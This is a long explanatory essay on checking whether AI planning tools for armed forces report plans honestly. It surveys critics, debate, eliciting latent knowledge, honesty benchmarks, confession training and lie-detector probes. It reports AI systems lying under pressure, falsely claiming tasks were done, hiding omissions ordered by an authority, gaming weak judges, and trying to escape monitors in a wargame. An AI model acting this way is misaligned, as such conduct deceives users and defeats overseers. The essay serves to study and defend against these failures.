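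OpenAI later built CriticGPT, a stronger critic for computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). It trained the model largely on programs into which contractors had inserted a subtle bug. The contractors recorded the bug, then rated critiques knowing what a good one should find. On programs with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience and took about 50 minutes per program.

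The critic also found faults that people had missed. McAleese and colleagues ran it on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had called flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When the critic raised an objection, reviewers who saw it agreed in 24 per cent of cases that a problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 per cent of the "flawless" answers.

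CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones, and McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off but not eliminate it. Contractors who edited the critic's output caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. A headquarters could divide the work the same way. If the critic lists 40 possible omissions and each takes a minute to check, two officers can finish in 20 minutes and pass on the three or four that matter. The approver should not get the raw list, because she may stop reading after 35 false alarms.

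Armed forces could also train an AI critic on deliberately sabotaged summaries. An officer would take a sound page, delete the line about the hospital, and record the deletion. A few hundred such pages would be enough to train the critic, and a few hundred more to measure how often it misses a deletion. The pages should also include faults like the one with the convoy, which exist only in a combination of entries, because McAleese and colleagues used mostly short programs and did not study bugs spread over many lines.

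### Debate

A critic's objection may be correct but not decisive, because the planner had a good reason for the choice. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one, so that both systems would do best by telling the truth. Each round would narrow the dispute to one part of the previous claim, until the judge had to rule only on a small point.

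In the example of the invented plan, system A defends the claim that the page hides nothing decisive. System B replies that the page hides the hospital, and quotes the strike and the entry on the protected site. A quotes the choice of weapon, whose hazard area has a radius of 60 metres. B quotes the rule that the casualty estimate leaves out secondary explosions, and notes that the target is a fuel depot. The judge has read four short passages, and the remaining question is whether burning fuel could reach a tent 150 metres away. An engineer can answer that without seeing the plan.

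Quotations cannot prove A's claim that nothing is missing, but B can disprove it with just one. A wins if B finds nothing, so the reliability of the verdict depends on how well B searches.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Two copies of a model with access to the story argued for rival answers over three rounds, using at most 900 words in total. Software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single "consultant" model, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

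| Judge | No help | One consultant | Debate | Judge has the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | About 89% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | About 93% |

The human figure in the last column comes from an earlier study and is probably a little low for these questions.

When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, judges who watched a debate became more accurate, while judges who heard from a single consultant became less accurate. Persuasive skill did less harm when both sides had it, which is one answer to the worry that AI systems talk people into things. Judges could also tell fairly well when they were unsure. They gave 65 per cent of their verdicts with at least 75 per cent confidence, and 94 per cent of those were right. An approver could decide the cases she is confident about and send the rest to her staff.

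Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine kinds of question, with models from 2024 or earlier as both debaters and judges. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though judges who could read the text themselves did better still. When the judge had the same information but was less capable than the debaters, debate helped little or not at all. This suggests that debate would be more useful for questions like "Is there a hospital near any target?" than for judging whether a neighbouring state would treat the convoy as a provocation.

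They also tested an arrangement close to the one approvers have now, in which a single model chooses an answer and argues for it. The model convinced judges about equally well whether its answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the model, judges caught wrong answers much more often but accepted right ones slightly less often. That tradeoff should suit an approver who fears a bad strike more than a delay.

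She should still expect to uphold many mistaken objections. If 100 pages in 1,000 hide something decisive and she is right 88 per cent of the time on both kinds of page, she upholds 88 correct objections and 108 mistaken ones. When she upholds an objection, someone should therefore look more closely at the disputed passage before anyone rejects the plan.

### Training a model to write pages that others can check

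Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, changed how the model that writes the solutions is trained instead of adding a critic. They trained three kinds of model in turn. A small "verifier" learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect ones that fooled it. Over many rounds, the helpful prover got more problems right and the verifier became harder to fool.

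As the training went on, people who had taken no part in it became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions in limited time, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

For military plans, a developer would start with plans whose faults are known. The helpful writer would be rewarded for accurate pages that a small verifier accepts, and the sneaky one for pages that get a known fault past it. Pages might then become easier for a small model to check, with short claims that each point to an entry in the plan. This differs from training on approval alone, the method used in Wen and colleagues' experiment, because the helpful writer is not rewarded for a convincing page that is wrong. But the developer must know which pages are wrong, and the training also produces a model practised in deceiving hurried readers, which should not be installed in a headquarters.

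### Whether checkers keep up with planners

These experiments used models that developers have since replaced. Newer models should write better critiques, but also plans with subtler faults, so whether AI checking becomes more effective depends on which of these changes happens faster.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures oversight in four games in which a "guard" tries to stop or expose a "Houdini". It rates the players on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points below her opponent wins about one game in eleven. It then estimates how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead of the first guard in general ability. The estimate allows for a chain of guards, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so three checks that each succeed 90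 per cent of the time all succeed only 73 per cent of the time.

| Game | Estimated success of the oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would get 50 per cent in the debate game, so that result is no better than the others.

The wargame is a story about a fictional company whose AI system tries to win trust and escape while another model monitors it. A third model narrates five months of events and decides who has won. The story contains no war plan, so the 9.4 per cent is not an estimate of how often a checker would catch a fault in a military summary. The figure also depends on straight lines fitted to the results and on models that were told to deceive.

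In debate and the wargame, more capable models made better guards but hardly better Houdinis. In the backdoor game, they made better Houdinis but hardly better guards, mainly because they more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for tasks in which the guard starts with an advantage and gains more than the Houdini from extra ability. Checking whether entry 2,311 matches a sentence on the page probably fits that description better than checking whether a plan contains a hidden fault.

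### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate can fail even when the honest side knows that the other side is wrong. The researcher Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020 under the name "obfuscated arguments". For example, two debaters may argue about a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but no known method finds them in reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, divides all the smaller numbers into intervals, and claims that each interval contains no factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but the opponent has to say which one and loses because they can't.

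A long plan can hide a false claim in a similar way. The plan may need 5 per cent more fuel than is in stock, so some unit must run out, but which one depends on thousands of movements. System A claims that each of the plan's eight sections has enough fuel. If the rules require B to pick the false claim, B will probably pick the wrong one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different rules, which shift the burden to the plan's defender, called the prover. The prover still splits the claim into parts, and the other side, the estimator, only gives the probability that each part is true. The prover must then choose one part and say whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process on the chosen part until a person can judge what is left. The further off the estimate was, the larger the prover's reward.

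If one of the eight sections is short of fuel and neither side can tell which, the estimator gives each section a 1 in 8 chance of being the bad one. The section the prover picks is probably sound, and if it is, the estimate was off by only 12.5 percentage points. At the next level, with ten groups in the section, the estimate for each group is off by only 1.25 points, so a prover that can't locate the flaw gains almost nothing by hiding it.

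Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with moderately more computing power than the prover can hold its own, on average, against any dishonest argument. An honest prover wins if it knows the answers to its own subclaims and its argument is stable. Stability means that small doubts about the parts cause only limited doubt about the whole:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance that any one part is wrong, and ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the parts. If a plan fails when any of its eight sections fails, ρ is 8, and a 2 per cent chance of failure in each section can mean up to a 16 per cent chance that the plan fails. If any six sections are enough for the plan to work, it fails only when at least three sections fail, so ρ drops to 8/3 and the plan's chance of failure is at most about 5 per cent.

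So a plan with reserves is easier to defend under these rules than one in which everything must work, and a correct but fragile argument may lose. Many commanders would accept that bias, but it is a problem for claims such as "no strike will hit a school", which a single exception makes false.

The protocol is so far only theoretical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The estimator's workload grows more than eightfold with each part added to a split, so a working version would have to divide the plan into only a few parts at a time.

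### Checkers that share the planner's mistakes

Adding more checkers helps less if they all miss the same things. Suppose each of several models misses 30 per cent of serious omissions. If their misses were independent, two models would both miss 9 per cent, and three would all miss under 3 per cent. But suppose no model notices 20 per cent of the omissions, perhaps because their training texts rarely mention that kind, and the remaining misses are independent. Each model still misses 30 per cent overall, but two together miss about 21 per cent and three miss about 20 per cent, and adding more models of the same kind would not bring the figure below 20.

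There is reason to expect planning models and the models that check them to miss some of the same faults, because developers train their models on similar texts and by similar methods. Kenton and colleagues noticed that judges from Google's Gemini family rated a rival company's model lower than its abilities seemed to justify, and suspected that models favour text from their own family. McAleese and colleagues warned that critic models could remove some human biases from the ratings used in training but add new, consistent ones. No public study appears to have measured how often planning models and their checkers miss the same faults in a military plan.

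A headquarters could easily test whether two checkers share blind spots by planting 100 faults and counting how many both miss. If each checker misses 30 and their misses are independent, both should miss about nine of the same faults, so a count of 21 would show that they share blind spots. The headquarters could then replace one of them with a different kind of checker, such as a plan validator or an officer who knows the district.

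Checkers also rely on the same data. Three models from three companies would all have missed the school in Minab if they had used the same outdated database, so at least one checker needs a different source, even if that checker is the least capable of the three.

### From stories and code to war plans

War plans differ in important ways from the short stories, programs and exam questions used in the experiments. In Khan's experiment, for example, everything the judges needed was in the story, whereas a plan may depend on an unwritten premise, such as that a neighbouring state will keep its airspace open. A debater can't quote an unwritten premise, but it can point out that one is missing. If it objects that "the plan sends 60 aircraft over this border and cites no agreement", the judge can check this, and the other side must produce the agreement or concede. Staff can also have a critic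 list everything that must be true for the plan to work, with the source and date for each item. Premises that neither people nor models identify will still go unchecked.

Secrecy makes these systems harder to train and use. Developers can't hire ordinary contractors to rate critiques of real war plans, and a debater can't quote a report that the judge isn't cleared to read. Developers can train the systems on invented plans instead, and officers with clearance can run the final tests on a classified network. If the decisive report is too secret for the judge, the software can at least notify her that it exists and refer the dispute to someone cleared to read it, though she then has to trust that person's ruling.

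Deadlines are less of an obstacle than they seem, because the AI systems do most of the reading and can run several debates at once while the staff does other work. The limit is the officers' time. A 900-word debate takes about four minutes to read, so an approver with half an hour can follow about seven. Someone or something must choose which seven, and a poor choice could hide the hospital from the approver as thoroughly as a poor summary could.

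The hardest objection is that it is difficult to verify that these methods work. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that this is because people struggle, by definition, to evaluate the tasks for which they need scalable oversight. Khan and colleagues could check their results because they knew the right answer to every question about the stories, but a war plan has no known right answers to check against.

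Researchers can make part of an answer key by planting faults, so that some omissions are known in advance. They also use a design called sandwiching, in which non-experts with AI help try to match the judgement of experts. To apply it to a war plan, a full staff could study the plan for a week and record every serious fault it found. Officers who had never seen the plan would then get one hour with an AI critic or a debate between AI systems, and the test would count how many of the staff's findings they reached. The staff would miss some faults, and a week of study can't settle whether an opponent would escalate, but the test would still show how much of a careful review can be reproduced in an hour.

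### When people write the plan and software criticizes it

A commander can also have the staff make the plan and an AI tool write it up. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, three staff officers described how their brigade of the 101st Airborne Division did this at an Army training centre in Louisiana. The plans officer worked out the courses of action by hand, at a map, with the commander and the operations officer. He then talked through the chosen scheme for 20 minutes while software transcribed him. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order. The brigade produced three complete orders during the exercise, each in about 23 hours.

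Before a meeting to coordinate the plan, the executive officer had an AI tool write hard questions about it. One was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. The officers had built the plan, so they could judge at once whether a question mattered and often knew where to look for the answer. The software's mistakes therefore do little harm. A pointless question wastes a minute, and if the software leaves out a question about the hospital, the plan is no worse than it was before.

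The drafting tool made more dangerous mistakes. The officers found wrong unit names, reversed phase lines (the lines on a map that units use to coordinate their advance), invented names for control measures, and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught these because they refused to treat the drafts as checked. Unlike someone approving a machine-made plan, they also had the advantage of already knowing what the order was supposed to say. The article can't show how many errors they missed.

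The officers' account is weak evidence that the arrangement produces better plans. They were describing their own work, and no other brigade planned the same operations without AI for comparison. They judged their pace to be much faster than that of most brigades but gave no measurements. The tools also ran on unclassified networks with a reliable connection, which the officers did not expect to have in a war.

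People don't always produce good plans either. In the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment, fewer than half the options people produced under time pressure were viable. A critic might have increased that share, but the experiment did not include one.

The reverse arrangement also gives up most of the speed. Twenty-three hours is quick for a brigade order, but far too slow for an officer who must respond to an attack within minutes. Staffs could write plans for foreseeable attacks in advance, as planners already do for the president's nuclear options, and use software to check them for weeks. For an attack that nobody foresaw, the commander would have to choose between a machine-made plan that her staff has barely checked and a much simpler one that her officers can write and understand in time.

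## Finding out whether the system says what it knows

Critics and debaters can quote only what has been written down. Suppose the invented plan and its summary both list a targeted warehouse as empty, but the planning system internally represents it as occupied, based on a rise in electricity use and a few telephone signals. An AI critic comparing the two texts would find no discrepancy, and an officer checking the imagery would see only a closed door.

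A summary can therefore look faithful and accurate while the system that wrote it is dishonest. Researchers have studied this mostly with general knowledge questions and office tasks, and none of the main experiments used a military plan.

### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and planning software that searches for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed a good result whatever had happened. The prediction model would in some sense "know" about the tampering, because it would have to account for it to predict what the cameras show. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is how to train the model to report such facts.

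The standard example is a diamond in a room with a camera. A robber puts a screen in front of the camera, plays a film of the room with the diamond in place, and takes the diamond. To find out what the prediction model represents, developers train a "reporter", which reads the model's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. They ask it whether the diamond is still on its pedestal and reward it when it gives the same answer as a person who has watched the camera footage.

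Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts into words what the prediction model represents. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the camera would conclude and reports that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
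| A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a screen | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the cases in the first two rows correctly, but both reporters match those labels, so even ten thousand such cases wouldn't distinguish one reporter from the other. If someone labels a case like the last one from the camera picture alone, the label will be wrong, and training on it will reward the human simulator.

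In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the report, invited solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center gave $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions to 56 of the 197 entries, and it published a counterexample to each main family of proposals. One proposal uses the example of a robber who makes repeated attempts, putting up the screen in half the time on each, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the film. The direct translator would give almost the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator's answer would jump from "stolen" to "safe". A developer could therefore penalize reporters whose answers jump when the prediction model's state has hardly changed. The objection was that a tiny change to the state may greatly change its meaning, as when the model stores facts as sentences and the word "not" is inserted.

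The Center wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so its counterexamples could assume whatever inner workings would defeat a proposal. These counterexamples don't show that current language models behave like human simulators. A model trained on human writing might start out closer to either reporter, since the writing includes many examples of people telling the truth, but the model has also been trained extensively to predict what people would write.

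### The same problem in a planning tool

Suppose a developer trains summarizing software on 1,000 exercise plans. Officers study each plan for a day, and the software earns a reward when its page matches their findings. This training could produce software that reports what the system represents, or software that reports what it predicts careful officers would find. Both would write the same pages for the exercise plans. On the real plan, the second kind would describe the warehouse as empty, because no officer would have connected the electricity use with the telephone signals.

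Unlike software tuned for approval, software that predicts what officers would find still reports bad news that they could have found themselves, such as the field hospital 150 metres from the fuel depot. It would pass a test with planted faults if the testers planted only faults that officers can find.

The developer could add exercises in which people secretly occupy a building that the officers believe is empty, and grade the page against the exercise controllers' records. This should help, but software that predicts the controllers' records would also score perfectly, and it would still fail on facts that nobody records. Christiano and colleagues considered a series of richer training sets of this general kind and argued that none solved the problem.

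*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, says the core difficulty in finding out what an AI system knows is mapping its model of the world onto a person's. A planning system may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to "people in the warehouse", only a pattern across thousands of numbers that slightly changes how it ranks the warehouse as a target. Someone would then have to decide whether that pattern counts as representing the warehouse as occupied.

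### Asking the same question twice

A more practical test is to ask a model about the same fact twice, once with a "pressure prompt" that pushes it to give a false answer and once with neutral questions. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,500 examples for this test in *The MASK Benchmark*. Each contains a factual proposition, the true answer, a pressure prompt and neutral questions about the same fact.

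They asked for the fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they added two indirect questions. If a model's answers disagreed, they recorded that it had no belief. Otherwise they treated its neutral answer as its belief and counted a lie whenever its statement under pressure was different. Applied to the line "The warehouse is empty", the rules give these verdicts:

| Truth | Neutral answers | Verdict on "empty" |
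|---|---|---|
| Occupied | Occupied | Lie |
| Empty | Occupied | Lie, although the line is true |
| Occupied | Empty | Honest but wrong |
| Occupied | Inconsistent | No belief, so no lie |

Among ten leading models of early 2025, xAI's Grok 2 lied most often (in 63 per cent of the examples) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often (27 per cent). Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but also lied more. The automatic scoring agreed with human labels in 86 per cent of 150 cases. When Ren and colleagues took OpenAI's GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its previous answer had been a lie, its replies matched the benchmark's scoring in 84 per cent of cases.

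These rates are a poor guide to how often a planning tool would lie, because the prompts are meant to provoke lies and all the models are now old. One type of prompt resembles the approver's situation. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes it as privately giving the model certain facts and encouraging it to misrepresent them to the user. But MASK counts only explicit falsehoods, so a page that left out the hospital would not count as a lie.

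A headquarters could adapt the method to catch some omissions too. Staff would ask the planning system the same five questions about each of the 400 targets in a fresh session that doesn't mention the approver's page, and ordinary code would compare the answers with the page. Officers would spend no time on the 2,000 answers unless one differed from the page. However, the answers from the fresh session are only more statements by the same system. A human simulator would answer "empty" every time, so MASK's rules would class it as honest.

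Researchers have tested newer models differently, by comparing the models' reports with a log of what they did. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 477 everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out a mailbox. Each task included some added pressure, such as an order from someone in authority or a file that would not open. A model judge counted a report as deceptive if it materially misled the user about what the model had seen or done. An honest admission of failure did not count as deceptive.

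Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave deceptive reports in 24.8 per cent of the runs on which the judge reached a decision, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 15 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra in 1.7 per cent. Claude Opus 5 gave none in 472 runs. The judge reached no decision on about 15 per cent of Astra's runs, so Astra's true rate may be higher. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the nine models, so it judged its own reports too. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of searches, deleted no emails and reported that it had deleted all of them. A planning tool that checked 380 targets and claimed to have checked 400 would be making the same kind of false report.

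For most models, tasks with a directive from an authority produced the largest number of deceptive reports, though the counts are not adjusted for the number of tasks of each kind. In one such task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed a notice to leave certain songs out of a playlist and did not tell the user, who had asked for all of them. Before buying a planning tool, an armed force could test whether the tool leaves out a route without telling the user when a higher headquarters orders it to.

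### Training a model to confess

Developers can also train a model to report its own faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model was told to write a "confession" listing every requirement the answer should have met, whether it had met each one, and any doubtful judgement calls. A separate reward model scored the confession for honesty alone. The confession did not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model was not penalised for admitting that it had cheated.

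In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of other lengths and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each. In its confession, it admitted that the counts were wrong.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. OpenAI's wording implies that this is a share of all answers, including those that followed the instructions. The model would therefore have failed to confess about 9 per cent of its violations if it broke its instructions in half the cases, and 44 per cent if it broke them in a tenth.

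OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool. During training, the model's main answers scored higher with that judge but actually got worse. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a false one that convinces the judge.

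That explanation depends on the judge being able to follow the evidence. Suppose a judge would notice an unconfessed omission 1 per cent of the time, but would misunderstand a true, complicated confession and mark it as false 5 per cent of the time. If both outcomes carry the same penalty, the model does better by confessing to something trivial and leaving out the omission. The guarded diamond example has the same problem, because training can't favour the truth where the judge sees no difference. Developers can reduce the problem by planting violations and telling the judge about them in advance, but they have to hope that the habit of confessing carries over to violations that nobody planted.

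OpenAI calls the work a small-scale proof of concept. It found that nearly all the missed confessions came from real confusion, when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realized it had made a mistake. Confessions also worked when the model answered without a chain of thought, which would be useful if future models write down less of their reasoning.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software switches off while the model does its normal work, so training the reporter can't make the main model worse at its job. The paper also describes a 2025 experiment in which models that had learned to admit mistakes on simple factual questions also admitted hidden objectives in adversarial tests.

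The staff could ask for a confession with each approver's page, listing any protected site omitted from the page that lies within 500 metres of a target, any unconfirmed report that the page presents as fact, and any check that the page claims but the software did not carry out. Each item would point an officer to a line she could look up. Armed forces would also have to avoid punishing confessions after training ends, because vendors will have a reason to make confessions rarer if buyers prefer the tool that produces the fewest.

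### Reading the numbers inside the model

When a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the model is being deceptive:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of numbers, w the weights and b a constant. Researchers fit w and b to examples of honest and dishonest text. They often score a probe by pairing random honest answers with random dishonest ones and measuring the fraction of pairs it ranks in the right order. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

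von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, re-tested eight earlier probes, including several that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had published in 2025 for detecting strategic deception. They had three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently stated as an ordinary assistant.

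The best of the earlier probes, trained on role-play by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, scored 0.94 on Meta's Llama 3.3. But only the false answers came with an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the instruction. When von Klinski and colleagues put true and false answers after the same instruction, the score fell to 0.82. Another probe by the same group fell from 0.86 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing.

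A follow-up test suggests one reason. Researchers told the model to answer simple questions in square brackets, then supplied a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, so they seem to have tracked obedience more closely than truth. If someone has instructed military software to keep the page reassuring, such a probe might flag a true warning, which disobeys the instruction, rather than a false reassurance, which obeys it.

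Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe partly on cases where obeying meant giving a wrong answer. It scored 0.98 on the characters, even when the same instruction came before both answers. It scored 1.0 on the follow-up tests, but this is less impressive because they had designed its training to remove exactly the confusions those tests check for. They expect that other confusions remain. They also tested no model with more than 70 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

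Armed forces often can't see inside the commercial models they use. Zhang and colleagues tried to get around this by giving Gemini's transcripts to a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probing that model's internal states as it read them. Their probe for explicit falsehoods scored 0.979. But the method examines the model that reads the report, not the one that wrote it, so it works more like an additional critic than a lie detector attached to the author. It would probably miss the warehouse case, because nothing in the transcript mentions the people inside.

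In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues presented a method that doesn't need examples of lies, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical table that records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. What it finds is called the J-space. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active in Claude's J-space, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

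An engineer with access to a planning model could look for concepts such as "civilians" while the model writes its line about the warehouse. Finding that concept would be a reason to look at the building again, but it would not prove dishonesty, since a model may need the concept to conclude that there are no civilians. Not finding it would be even weaker evidence, because much of what a model does, including recalling simple facts, bypasses the J-space. There seems to be no published test of the method on summaries of plans.

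### What an alarm is worth

Even a good detector's alarms will often be false if dishonest summaries are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of summaries are dishonest, and a detector catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 summaries, it would flag 95 of the 100 dishonest ones and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones. So 95 of its 194 alarms, or 49 per cent, would be correct.

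The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common dishonesty is. With the same detector, 91 per cent of alarms would be right if one summary in ten were dishonest, but only 9 per cent if one in a thousand were. Nobody knows what proportion of military summaries are dishonest.

Real detectors may perform worse than the invented one. Zhang and colleagues report how their probe for falsehoods performed at three settings, and the table applies those figures to the same 10,000 summaries.

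| Detector | Dishonest summaries flagged (of 100) | Honest summaries flagged (of 9,900) | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| Zhang and colleagues, strict setting | 19 | 99 | 16% |
| Middle setting | 57 | 198 | 22% |
| Loose setting | 100 | 495 | 17% |

The last three rows are only a rough guide because the researchers had just 37 runs with falsehoods to catch. They also counted catches per run but false alarms per turn, so the false alarm rate for a whole page could be different.

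An approver who gets an alarm from the hypothetical detector should not reject the plan on that basis alone, because about half of these alarms are false. But the alarm raises the chance that the page is dishonest from 1 to 49 per cent, so it may now be worth spending 45 minutes on a check that was not worth one minute before. She can postpone the strikes the alarm concerns and approve the rest. Her staff can then put neutral questions to the system in a fresh session and compare the disputed lines with sources that the system did not write. If the questioning confirms the alarm for 80 per cent of dishonest pages and 10 per cent of honest ones, and its errors are independent of the detector's, about 88 per cent of the confirmed alarms will be right.

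Checking the sources is less likely to settle the matter than it would be with an ordinary mistake. In the warehouse case, the officers would see the same closed door in the imagery. They would need to ask the system what else it had received about the building, or send someone to look.

If the detector does not raise an alarm, the chance that the page is dishonest falls from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, but only as long as the detector keeps working. If a developer rejects every version of the software that sets off the detector, the version that passes may be more honest, or it may be dishonest in a way that the detector misses. Von Klinski and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Cundy and Gleave whose title states that training with lie detectors "can Induce Honesty or Evasion". An armed force could withhold one detector from the developer and use it only for testing.

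### Known lies and uncertain beliefs

To measure how many lies a method catches, researchers need a set of known lies. They collect these by putting a model under pressure, having it play a role, or asking another model to write some. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had too few real cases of concealment to train their probes, so they had Gemini 3.8 Flash invent more. The measured catch rate applies to lies of the same kind as those in the test set. If a planning system misled approvers in a way no tester had thought of, the test set would contain no examples of it, so the measured rate would not fall.

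What a model believes is also hard to define. Ren and colleagues took a belief to be an answer that stays the same across neutral questions. Von Klinski and colleagues used what the ordinary assistant consistently states, and discarded the questions it got wrong. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by judging reports only against the log. These definitions work well enough for the shape of the Earth or the number of deleted emails, but a plan is largely about recent and uncertain events. A system might put the chance that the warehouse is occupied at 40 per cent under one wording of the question and 60 per cent under another. Neither "empty" nor "occupied" would then match what the system represents, and the honest answer would be that it can't tell.

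A system can also be honest and wrong. If software had represented the school in Minab as a military building because the database listed it as one, and had reported this, it would have passed every honesty test.

### Whether these methods would have caught the Chinese ship error

The public accounts of the false report on the Chinese ship fit several explanations. The chatbot may have misread the intelligence and represented the cargo as nuclear components. In that case its report matched its internal representation, so a neutral question would have produced the same answer and a working lie detector would have found no lie. A confession probably would not have mentioned the error either, because a model can't admit a mistake it has not noticed. OpenAI gave unnoticed mistakes as one of the main reasons models failed to confess.

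The chatbot may instead have had no settled answer and given one that sounded certain. If so, asking about the cargo five times in separate sessions might have produced five different cargoes, and the analyst would have seen within minutes that the answer was a guess. MASK's consistency check would be useful here even though nobody had lied. Asking the chatbot to list its uncertainties might also have helped, if it had replied that no document named the material.

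The chatbot may also have internally represented something in the manifest or the signals intelligence that contradicted its conclusion, and left it out. The error would have been dishonest, in the sense used here, only in that case. Any check would have had to come before the analyst used AI again to put the conclusion into the standard report format, because if that second step received only the conclusion, the software could have repeated it honestly, with no doubts for a check to find.

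The analyst's prompts and the chatbot's answers would help show which of these happened, but no public account includes them. CNN could not identify the cargo or the chatbot, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN also did not specify the ship's destination.
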